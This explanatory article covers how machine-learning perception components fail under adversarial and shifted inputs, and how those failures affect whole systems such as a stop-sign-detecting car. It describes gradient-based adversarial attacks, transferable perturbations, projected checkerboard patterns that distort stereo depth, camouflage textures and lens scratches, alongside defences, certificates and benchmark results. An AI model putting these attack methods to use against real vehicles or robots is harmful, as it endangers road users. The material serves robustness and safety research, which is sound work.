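# How machine-learning components degrade under adversarial and unfamiliar inputs, and how the degradation spreads through whole systems

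## Components, systems and what is not known about the link between them

Machine learning builds software from examples. To make a program that recognises stop signs, engineers collect photographs, label the ones that show a stop sign, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Cars, medical devices, factory robots and office software now use such models as components. The models are usually most accurate on inputs that resemble the training examples. Their accuracy falls when conditions change (fog, a new camera, another country's signs), and it can fall sharply when somebody deliberately tampers with the input. *Degradation* is this drop in performance from the level the model reaches on inputs like the training examples.

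Other software, machines and people usually act on a model's output, so the harm from a wrong answer depends on what they do with it. A car may drive correctly through a second of bad detections, or it may run a stop sign because of them. Researchers have studied models' errors in great detail, but the consequences of those errors much less. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report on learned models in equipment that can injure people or damage property, makes this imbalance one of its main criticisms.

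### Components and systems

A *component* is one learned model inside a larger system, such as an object detector in a car or a language model acting as one agent in a team. The *system* is that component together with the software, hardware, people and surroundings that act on its output.

Safety engineers draw the boundary this wide because safety is a property of the whole system. A model on its own cannot be unsafe, according to *Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter last updated in 2024. Harm becomes possible when something acts on the model's output, as when a controller accelerates a vehicle based on a prediction or a physician follows a recommended radiation dose. Accidents often happen while every part works as specified, because the parts interact in a way nobody anticipated. Engineers can also build a safe system from parts that fail. The chapter borrows an example from the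 safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which thicker walls improve a gas tank as a component by making it less likely to burst. If the thick-walled tank does burst, though, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A tank with thinner walls and a relief valve can be safer.

### A car that has to stop

Take a car that approaches a stop sign with a camera as its only means of seeing the sign. Four pieces of software stand between the image and the brakes:

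- The **detector**, a learned model, searches each video frame for a stop sign and reports where it is.
- The **tracker** links these reports over time. It keeps an estimate of the sign's position and can carry that estimate through a few frames in which the detector reports nothing.
- The **planner** chooses a path and a speed, which should reach zero at the stop line.
- The **brake controller** turns the planned speed into braking force.

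Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, assembled a pipeline like this one in a driving simulator. They argue that the simulation has to model the vehicle's physical properties (how hard it can brake, where the camera sits) and the driving situation (the speed limit, the position of the sign, the rule that the car must obey) as well as the software. The system also runs in a *closed loop*, meaning that its actions change the inputs it receives next. Once the car brakes, the next frame shows the sign from a different distance than it would have otherwise.

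There are two ways to score this car. A *component-level metric* uses only the detector's outputs. The usual one is the rate of missed detections per frame, which is the share of frames with a visible sign in which the detector fails to report it. A *system-level outcome* is something the whole car does, here whether it passes the stop line. Wang and colleagues also expressed this as a rate, the share of simulated runs in which the car crossed the line.

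The two scores can come apart easily. Suppose that two detectors each miss the sign in ten frames out of a hundred. If one detector's misses are scattered, the tracker will probably bridge them and the car stops as usual. If the other's misses all fall together, just where braking has to begin, the car may brake late. The per-frame score is identical. (The gap is real as well as conceivable: Wang and colleagues found that attacks with component-level success rates as high as 71% produced no stop-line violation at all.)

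Things that have nothing to do with the detector can also decide the outcome. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, compute the distance a car needs to stop as the distance it covers before reacting plus the distance it covers while braking:

stopping distance = (s × r) / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

The result is in metres, with s the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 miles per hour (48.3 km/h), with a reaction time of one second and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the two terms are 13.4 and 12.4 metres, or about 26 metres together. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25, the second term triples and the total is nearly 51 metres. Suppose a detector first recognises the sign at 35 metres, and the sign stands at the stop line. The car stops about 9 metres before the line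 on the dry road but overshoots it by about 16 metres on the wet road, even if the detector's output is the same in every frame. Rain would normally make the images worse as well, which this calculation leaves out.

### Unfamiliar inputs and hostile ones

Mathematical descriptions of training usually treat the labelled examples as draws from a probability distribution over pairs of an input and its correct label, called the *training distribution*, P_train(X, Y). A *distribution shift* is a difference between this distribution and the one the component meets in use: P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_use(X, Y). *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, bases its definitions on this inequality, which covers a change in the inputs, in the relation between inputs and labels, or in both. The inequality does not identify what changed in the world. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional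 Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about the term "out-of-distribution", which can refer to a change in the starting conditions, the sensors, the dynamics of the environment, or several of these.

Many authors apply "out-of-distribution" to whole datasets, but applying it to single inputs is more useful for following one error through a system. An *out-of-distribution input* is then one that the training distribution makes very unlikely or impossible. Usage varies widely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines out-of-distribution data in its glossary as data from a different time, and possibly from different conditions, than the training data. Read literally, this definition covers nearly every input a deployed model receives.

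An input can also be unfamiliar to a model but still part of the job the model is meant to do. Engineers define that job by an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which the system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but may appear in so few training images that the model never learns it. The model may also fail to learn another sign because of how the engineers set up the training, and no description of the domain would reveal that gap. The car needs to detect that it has left its domain in the first case, while in the other two the model is failing at the job itself.

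In practice, it is hard to tell which inputs the training data cover. A camera image contains so many numbers that any two images are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, as the National Academies committee points out. Many projects also train on data gathered for another purpose.

An *adversarial input* is one that someone chose in order to make a component err. In the standard demonstration, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after a small, calculated change to many pixels. The two pictures look identical to a person, so an adversarial input can seem familiar. An input can also be unfamiliar without being adversarial, as when a detector trained on clear-weather images encounters fog.

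The categories overlap because "out-of-distribution" describes how probable an input was under the training distribution, while "adversarial" describes how the input came about. In a simulation by Vassilev and colleagues, somebody had altered the contrast, texture and colour of a stop sign, which plausibly puts it in both categories. Another of their runs, in which a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, is harder to classify. The average confidence of five detectors was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed the chosen threshold of 0.75 only when the car was less than 14 metres away. The researchers list the ambulance among their "adversarial" conditions. By the definition above, it is adversarial only if someone parked it there to hide the sign from cars, although the image would be the same either way.

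*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats an adversarial attack as a shift to a new distribution close to the original one. This is mathematically sound, but it hides a practical difference in how predictable the inputs are. Engineers can estimate the frequency of fog from weather records and use it in a risk calculation. An attacker looks for whatever input works, so past frequencies are a poor guide to the next attack. Engineers have also tended to assign attacks and natural shifts to different people. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) argues that the weaknesses of learned perception cause both safety and security failures, and that neither safety analysis nor security analysis alone catches all of them.

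### What the National Academies committee found missing

The best image classifier cited by the National Academies committee gets 97.0% of pictures right on ImageNet, a standard benchmark, while a common requirement for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone. That conclusion seems right, but the factor of thirty million needs some care, because it compares a component's error rate on benchmark photographs with a requirement for a whole system. Nobody can say how much better the classifier would have to become without knowing which of its errors the rest of the system would tolerate. The committee proposes designing systems that meet the requirement even though their learned components do not, for instance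 by adding radar and lidar (ranging by laser) for the moments when the camera fails.

Thomas Dietterich, a committee member, told Frueh (2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*) that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case in high-risk situations.

The committee separates *learner-centric* evaluation, which assesses an individual model, from *application-centric* evaluation, which assesses the integrated system in the setting where people will use it. It distinguishes three properties that either kind might measure. *Reliability* is good performance under controlled and expected conditions. *Robustness* is continued good performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected, such as a slight shift away from the training data. *Resilience* is the ability to perform, or to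 recover, under conditions that nobody predicted. For the car, these might mean stopping on a clear day, stopping in light fog, and stopping safely after mud covers the camera.

Machine-learning researchers, in the committee's account, have concentrated on the reliability of models, have more recently taken up their robustness, and have left resilience largely alone. Application-centric evaluation is ["largely a green field"](#)

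The National Academies committee found little in the academic literature, standards or engineering practice about evaluating systems once a machine-learning model is in place. In Research Gap 9, it calls for application-centric methods that cover all three properties across a system's whole life.

In Research Gap 10, the committee says that general performance scores are usually not enough to evaluate safety, so researchers need metrics and guardrails for particular variables, scenarios and tasks. One reason is that engineers often cannot tell why a large model does well or badly, so they cannot trace a change in a safety metric to a cause in the model. Another is that a safety metric tracks one operational quantity with as much else as possible held fixed, which a benchmark score does not do. The committee adds that meaningful safety metrics for the model itself are nearly impossible to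 develop when a system cannot recognise that it has left its operational design domain.

Both gaps arise because learned components lack the written specifications that engineers consult when they combine ordinary components. A learned component has only its training examples, which are always incomplete. The National Academies committee's findings follow largely from this. Learned components have significant error rates, so the system has to hedge against their uncertainty, for example by slowing down before an object it cannot identify. In many settings the system will meet novel things even inside its domain, so engineers need an ongoing process for finding them and retraining. Before deployment, engineers cannot check some of the assumptions that a component's validity depends on, most importantly that the training data vary in all the ways that novel inputs will.

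The committee also calls for redesigning the components so that they maintain a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain. *Safety* expresses more doubt about this approach. It recommends treating every learned model as unreliable and focusing mainly on what happens after a mistake. The committee wants such safeguards too, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to expect from better models.

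The report covers what was known at the end of 2024 about physical systems such as cars, medical robots and the power grid. It leaves out chatbots and other purely digital systems. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes research on whether a perception error matters for the driving that follows, and reports that safety specialists already regard aggregate scores as insufficient. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that perception modules may optimise detection metrics that are only weakly related to planning.

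### What a full account would contain

To predict what a degraded component does to a system, one would need a mapping from inputs to component errors and another from those errors to system-level outcomes. For the car, let c stand for the conditions of one approach to the sign (weather, speed, road surface) and e for the complete record of the detector's errors during it, including when each occurred. Then

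P(car passes the line | c) = Σₑ P(e | c) × P(car passes the line | e, c)

where the sum runs over all possible error records. The first factor is the mapping from inputs to errors and the second is the mapping from errors to outcomes. The equation is only the law of total probability, so it is true of any such car. The trouble is in filling it in.

A missed-detection rate reduces the error record e to a single number and omits the timing of the errors, on which the second factor may depend heavily. Both factors also depend on the conditions c. A wet road can blur the image and lengthen the braking distance, so a second factor measured on a dry road cannot be reused for a wet one. In a closed loop, the first factor, P(e | c), depends on the car's braking as well as the detector, because braking determines which images the detector sees next. A test on recorded video leaves out this effect.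 When there is an attacker, the first factor is no longer a stable frequency, and one has to ask instead which error records the attacker can cause.

Safety engineers have methods for working on the second mapping. *Safety* describes forward analysis, which starts from a possible mistake and asks what hazards it could cause, and backward analysis, which starts from a hazard and looks for mistakes that could cause it. Backward analysis is important for setting targets. Hodge and colleagues describe how developers derive each learned component's safety requirements from those of the system by analysing how the component could contribute to a hazard. For the stop-sign car, developers would start from how often the car may pass the line and work back to which frames the detector may miss. These analyses produce lists of hazards and causes, but no method guarantees that the lists are complete.

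## How deliberately chosen inputs make a component fail

An attacker who wants the car to miss the stop sign can search for an input on which the detector fails, rather than wait for a bad camera frame. This search is possible because the detector is a mathematical function.

Let x be the image, y its correct label and θ the model's parameters. The *loss* L(θ, x, y) is the number that training tries to lower, and it is large when the model's answer is badly wrong. The attacker looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible:

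maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the correct answer the same. Without it, the attacker could replace the photograph of the stop sign with one of a tree, and "no sign" would be right. Most studies use the *maximum norm*, under which no pixel value may change by more than ε. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows a change of eight steps, or about 3% of the range. The *Euclidean norm* (the square root of the summed squares of the changes) limits the total change instead, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot.

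### Many small changes that add up

The problem has an exact solution for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. To push the score up, the attacker raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, each by the full ε. The score then rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, or ε‖w‖₁.

Suppose a linear classifier takes an image with 10,000 inputs, its weights are all of size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and each input may change by 0.01. If every change is chosen to push the score in the same direction, each one moves it by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they move it by 1.0. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.0001 × √10,000 = 0.01. If the sign of the score decides the answer and ordinary images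 score about 0.5 above or below zero, the chosen changes can flip the answer for nearly all images, while random changes flip almost none.

When the weights are all the same size, a perturbation aligned with them changes the output √n times as much as a typical random perturbation of the same size, where n is the number of inputs. This ratio grows with image resolution and is nearly 390 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

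Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. People can still read the altered digits because the originals are almost pure black and white. The same arithmetic explains why random noise is a poor substitute for an attacker's changes. Neural networks trained on digits with random noise up to the same size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

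### Searching with the gradient

A neural network is not linear and has no such formula, but the attacker can use its *gradient*. For each pixel value, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. The attacker computes it for the input in the same way that training computes it for the parameters. The simplest attack takes one step, moving every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, with a step equal to the smallest brightness difference that an 8-bit image can hold. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and staying within the limit. None of these attacks is guaranteed to find the worst permitted change, so a failed attack does not prove that the model is safe.

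Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, which an outsider may not have. Keeping them secret gives limited protection, because adversarial inputs often *transfer*, meaning that an input computed against one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore compute inputs against a substitute model and use them on the target. Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer between two digit classifiers, one ordinary and one trained to resist attack. Inputs made against the ordinary classifier caused a 19.6% error rate on the resistant one, and those made against the resistant classifier caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one.

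### Competing explanations

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are nearly linear. Designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Small changes to 10,000 inputs then add up much as they would in a linear model. The researchers' main evidence was the success of the one-step attack.

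*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks behave linearly between an image and its adversarial version. Many networks are piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat facets, and the paper introduces an algorithm that finds every facet along a straight line between two inputs. The line from an image to its one-step adversarial version crossed many facets, typically more than a line in a random direction did, whereas on the strict linear account both images should lie on the same facet. The gradients along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks were also more linear than ordinary ones, with up to five times fewer facets, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that blames linearity. The results still leave room for a weaker version of the theory, in which the starting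 gradient gets enough of the signs right for the one-step attack to work, even where it gets the sizes badly wrong.

The number of inputs can explain only part of this vulnerability. It clearly matters in the linear example, and other theorists have blamed high dimension itself, but two networks with the same number of inputs can differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained two networks of the same design on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under attack with ε = 8/255, the ordinary network got 0.7% of the pictures right and the one trained to resist attacks got 61.6%.

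A third account concerns what the networks learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives when an attacker picks the worst permitted change for every image:

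E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Some features predict the label well on ordinary photographs, but a tiny change to the image can make them indicate the wrong label. Standard training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, so a network will use these fragile features alongside more robust ones such as tails and ears.

In their main experiment, the researchers altered each training picture slightly so that an ordinary network misclassified it, for example taking a dog for a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to a person. A new network trained on these pictures did well on unaltered photographs with correct labels. It could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in real cats. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network scored 62.0%, against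 10% for guessing. They also ran a harder version, in which each class was always given the next class's label, so that learning from the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. That network still scored 33.4%.

This account explains transfer, since two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar fragile features, but it does not cover every adversarial input. Crawford and colleagues also built training sets from attacks designed not to transfer, and networks trained on those did no better than guessing. They call such inputs "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots specific to one trained network.

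To estimate how common the bugs are, the researchers trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and counted a successful attack as a bug if it barely moved the copies' answers. On an ordinary network, about 40% of attacks were bugs by this test at ε = 3/255, but only 0.2% were at ε = 8/255, a size that many benchmarks use. The test assumes that the copies learn the same features as the original, which is plausible for these image networks but may fail elsewhere. Applying the small random rotations, crops and colour shifts used in training returned about 86% of the non-transferring inputs to their correct label, whereas about 95% of ordinary attack inputs kept the wrong one.

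Researchers still disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people also recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they count as features at all, since features as useful as ordinary ones should also help a network learn good general-purpose descriptions of images. For changes of the size that benchmarks permit, the feature account seems the best supported of the three, mainly because the result from the mislabelled training set is hard to explain without it.

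### Training against the attack

*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training procedure. Ordinary training picks the parameters that minimise the average loss on the examples, and adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss the attacker can cause:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from the start of this section. Each training step runs a gradient attack on the current examples, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. This may not seem certain to work, because adjusting the parameters also changes which attack is worst. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies it with Danskin's theorem, which implies that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case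 loss. The justification is still partly empirical, because the theorem requires the true worst case and a gradient attack only approximates it. The method also takes a lot of computation, since every training step includes an attack.

An early version of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Both figures come from the same one-step attack used in training, so they are weak evidence of how the classifier would handle stronger attacks. When the trained network still got an adversarial input wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%, which is a problem for any later component that relies on confidence to spot errors.

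Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Crawford and colleagues' experiment, it fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. The feature account predicts such a loss, because the fragile features help with ordinary images and adversarial training discourages the network from using them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust ones were less accurate on ordinary images by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of those comparisons use a similar design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches only, the range is 4.0 to 14.0 points. Accuracy does not always fall, however. Adversarial training reduced the error rate of Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier on ordinary digits from 0.94% to 0.84%.

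### Bounds that hold for every permitted change

A successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable at one input. Proving that the model is robust at that input requires a bound on everything the attacker could do, which researchers call a *certificate*.

In the linear model, the simplest case, no permitted change can move the score by more than ε‖w‖₁, which was 1.0 in the example with 10,000 inputs. An image that scores 1.2 is therefore safe against every permitted change, including those nobody has thought of, but some permitted change can alter the classification of an image that scores 0.8.

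Finding the exact maximum change in a deep network's output usually takes too much computation, so verification methods calculate an upper limit instead. If even a change of that size would leave the answer the same, the image is certified. When the limit is loose, some safe images are not certified. Another approach, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. The larger the majority, the larger the change to the image (in the Euclidean norm) that provably cannot overturn the result, up to a small statistical error from using a finite number of copies. The share of images that are really safe lies between the certified share and the share that survives all known attacks.

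*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* shows what testing at separate points can miss. The paper examines a network that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The researchers first sampled situations at intervals along a line, with another aircraft approaching head-on from various distances. In one stretch, every sample gave the advice "weak left". The exact method, which covers every point on the line, found a region of "strong left" inside that stretch. By combining many such lines, the researchers also found a region behind the aircraft where the network advised a weak turn *towards* the other aircraft. No attacker was involved in these failures. A certificate covers only the inputs someone chose to analyse, and lines include very few of the situations an aircraft can meet.

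### Scores on the standard benchmarks

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and goes on classifying correctly under every attack the testers try. The main public leaderboard for image classifiers, RobustBench, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Its documentation explains that it concentrates on robustness against actual attacks, and mostly leaves certificates aside. Bunzel's audit of July 2026 gives these figures for the most robust model in each category:

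| Benchmark | Permitted change | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean norm | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

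Bunzel notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the table describes the state of the benchmark and perhaps not the best that anyone could now build. (The ImageNet figure for the best ordinary model is lower than the 97.0% that the National Academies committee cites. Bunzel counts only a model's first answer, which may explain the difference.)

In the last row, the robust model is 12.2 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary model on normal images. On attacked images it is 62.12 points more accurate, if we assume that the ordinary model gets all of them wrong, which is pessimistic but not absurd. The robust model therefore gives more correct answers overall only if more than roughly 16% of images are attacked, and very few cameras face attacks that often. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and an attacker would choose the frames where an error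 does the most harm.

The scores depend heavily on ε. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 78.8% accuracy at 5/255, 61.6% at 8/255, 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. The usual limit of 8/255 is a convention, and attackers need not stay within it. A model that looks fairly robust at 8/255 can be nearly useless at 16/255.

A network's accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that one CIFAR-10 network scored 86.36% without an attack, 60.44% under a one-step attack and 49.73% under the stronger AutoAttack.

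Some defences stop gradient attacks only by spoiling the gradient, so adversarial inputs still exist. An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence, for instance to get around the spoiled gradient. RobustBench accepts results from adaptive attacks alongside AutoAttack, because a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence and developers may tune their models to resist it.

Keeping tests up to date is another problem. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, found 28 public software tools for testing robustness. Only five had received a code change in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. The inactive ones include CleverHans, one of the best-known libraries for adversarial testing. An inactive tool may still run well, but it tests models only against older attacks.

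### Patterns that change perceived distance

An attacker usually cannot edit the pixels from a real car's camera, so they have to change the scene or the camera itself. The change has to keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. Much of this research concerns stop signs, but measuring distance is just as important for driving.

A *stereo camera* measures distance with two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it has shifted between them. With focal length F (in pixels), lens separation B and shift d,

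distance = F × B / d

so nearby objects shift more. The weak step is finding the same point. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why stripes cause trouble: if a pattern repeats every s pixels, then shifts of d, d + s and d − s all match about equally well. Suppose F is 1,000 pixels and B is 0.12 metres. A car 12 metres ahead shifts by 10 pixels. If stripes on its back repeat every 5 pixels, a shift of 15 pixels fits too, and that corresponds to 8 metres. So does a shift of 5 pixels, which corresponds to 24.

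The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi, working with two universities in Japan, exploited this ambiguity on a real vehicle. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made an autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimate the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking. The weakness appeared in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in learned models. A small pattern in the right place could be enough, and the attacker could also make an obstacle seem farther away. A striped fence can have the same effect without any attacker.

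Repetition alone does not always distort the distance estimate. In *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 metres produced an estimate of 7.1 metres, presumably because the surroundings helped to settle the ambiguity. The researchers had to optimise the pattern's spacing to get a strong effect, so it is hard to say how often ordinary fences will mislead a car.

The University of Florida team's defences address the ambiguity directly. For conventional algorithms, the team added a check that recognises repeated patterns and stops the software from choosing a wrong match. For learned methods, they modified the model itself. Rampazzi contrasts this with training on more examples of troublesome patterns, which would not remove the cause. The approach looks sensible for stripes, but it will not help against attacks that work differently. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*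 (2025) describes one such attack, a camouflage texture that makes an object blend into the background in both images. The texture led a full driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) shows that a scratch on a camera lens produces streaks of light that shift the estimated distance. The attack still worked on a commercial stereo camera when only one of the two lenses was scratched. The researchers tried adversarial training as a defence, but defeated it by optimising the scratch again against the hardened model. They suggest inspecting the lens instead of relying on the model's distance estimates.

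### Inputs outside the tested set

A robust-accuracy score covers only the benchmark's test images and the images within ε of each. The checkerboard on the back of the car falls far outside that range because it turns dark pixels light and light ones dark, yet a driver would still see a car at the same distance. The limit ε was meant to capture changes that don't alter the correct answer, but it captures only a small part of them. Bunzel makes a similar point about corrupted images and distribution shift, where models may rank quite differently than they do under AutoAttack.

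Inputs that no attacker made can be just as far from the test images. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) tested twelve depth-estimating networks on 404 real stereo photographs of misleading surfaces, such as a screen showing a picture of a scene. The surfaces fooled the networks on 33.4% of the images overall. Limits on pixel changes don't apply to these photographs, because nobody changed any pixels.

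Certificates have the same restriction, even though they cover every permitted change. Engineers can compute one for a new image while the car is driving, but it guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, not that the answer is right. On a benchmark, the test labels show whether it is right. If the detector reports no stop sign in a foggy frame, a certificate can show that no small change to the frame would make the detector report one, but there may still be a sign there.

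## How components degrade when conditions change

How much accuracy a component loses under distribution shift depends on what has changed. One can write the joint distribution of inputs x and correct labels y as a product in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

The standard types of shift each change one factor:

- *Covariate shift* changes P(x), how often each kind of input occurs, and leaves P(y | x) alone. A stop-sign detector trained mostly in daylight may meet more night scenes, but a stop sign is still a stop sign.
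- *Label shift* changes P(y), how often each correct answer occurs, and leaves P(x | y) alone. Stop signs may be rarer on country roads but look the same there.
- *Concept shift* changes P(y | x), so the same input has a different correct answer. After a recession, loan applicants with the same income and debts may default more often.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large pretrained models, uses the same division. Real shifts often combine these types, and a system's own actions can also cause shifts.

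### The same test in a different population

Label shift can make a component much less useful even if the component behaves as before. Take a medical test with 90% sensitivity (it detects 90% of ill people) and 95% specificity (it clears 95% of healthy people). Among 1,000 people of whom 10% are ill, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy ones. Its *precision*, the share of positive results that are correct, is 90/135, or 67%. If only 1% are ill, it flags 9 of the 10 ill people and an average of 49.5 of the 990 healthy ones, so precision falls to 9/58.5, or 15%.

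Overall accuracy rises slightly, from 94.5% to 94.95%, because a larger share of the people tested are healthy and the test is more accurate for healthy people. A team that monitored only accuracy would see nothing wrong, even though most of the positive results doctors act on would now be false alarms.

If the model reports probabilities and engineers know the new prevalence, they can correct the probabilities with Bayes' theorem without retraining. The correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both populations, which is easy to get wrong. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested pretrained models for tabular data on HELOC, a credit dataset whose shift they classify as label shift. They found a moderate drop in ROC-AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above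 a random negative one. Pure label shift cannot cause such a drop, because it changes only how common each class is, while ROC-AUC depends only on P(x | y), the distribution of inputs within each class. So either the applicants within each class changed as well, or the drop is partly noise (the in-distribution test set had only 278 cases).

The usual correction for covariate shift weights each training example by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. This fails for inputs that never occurred in training, because there is nothing to reweight. It also corrects only for measured variables. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, divide a shift into an observable and an unobservable part and point out that established corrections deal only with the observable part. They instead assume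 a strength for the unobserved variables and calculate the worst performance that could result.

### A bound on the new error

The best-known theoretical result on this subject limits how much a model's error can grow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a family H of two-class models. For any model h in the family,

error_use(h) ≤ error_train(h) + ½ d + λ

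Here error_train is the error on fresh examples from the training distribution. The *divergence* d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on training-like inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. The last term, λ, is the combined error of the best joint model, which is the model in H with the lowest sum of errors on the two distributions.

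The proof uses the best joint model, h*. On the new inputs, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the new inputs exceeds the rate on the old ones by at most ½d. On the old inputs, they disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

The bound is seldom usable as a forecast. Calculating λ requires labels from the new conditions, and anyone with enough of them can measure the error directly. The divergence is also a worst case over every pair of models in the family. A family of large neural networks may well contain two that agree on every daylight image and disagree on every night image, which makes ½d equal to 1 and pushes the bound above 100%. Even a moderate bound gives only an upper limit. With a 5% error in training conditions, ½d = 0.30 and λ = 0.02, the new error can be anything up to 37%, including less than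 5%.

The bound is more useful as an explanation. If λ is large, no model in the family has low error both in training conditions and in use, so low error in training conditions is no reason to expect low error in use.

### Shortcuts

Models often degrade because they have learned a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a classifier trained on cows in pasture and camels in desert, which may label any animal on green grass a cow. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including image textures, rare words in text and clinical heuristics in medical data. Some of the fragile features that attackers exploit may also be shortcuts, though unlike grass they may not be visible to a person.

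Shortcuts also make it harder to classify shifts by type. If cows start appearing on beaches, the change is covariate shift with respect to the whole image, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. But for a model that looks only at the background, it amounts to concept shift, because sand used to go with the label "camel" and now goes with "cow".

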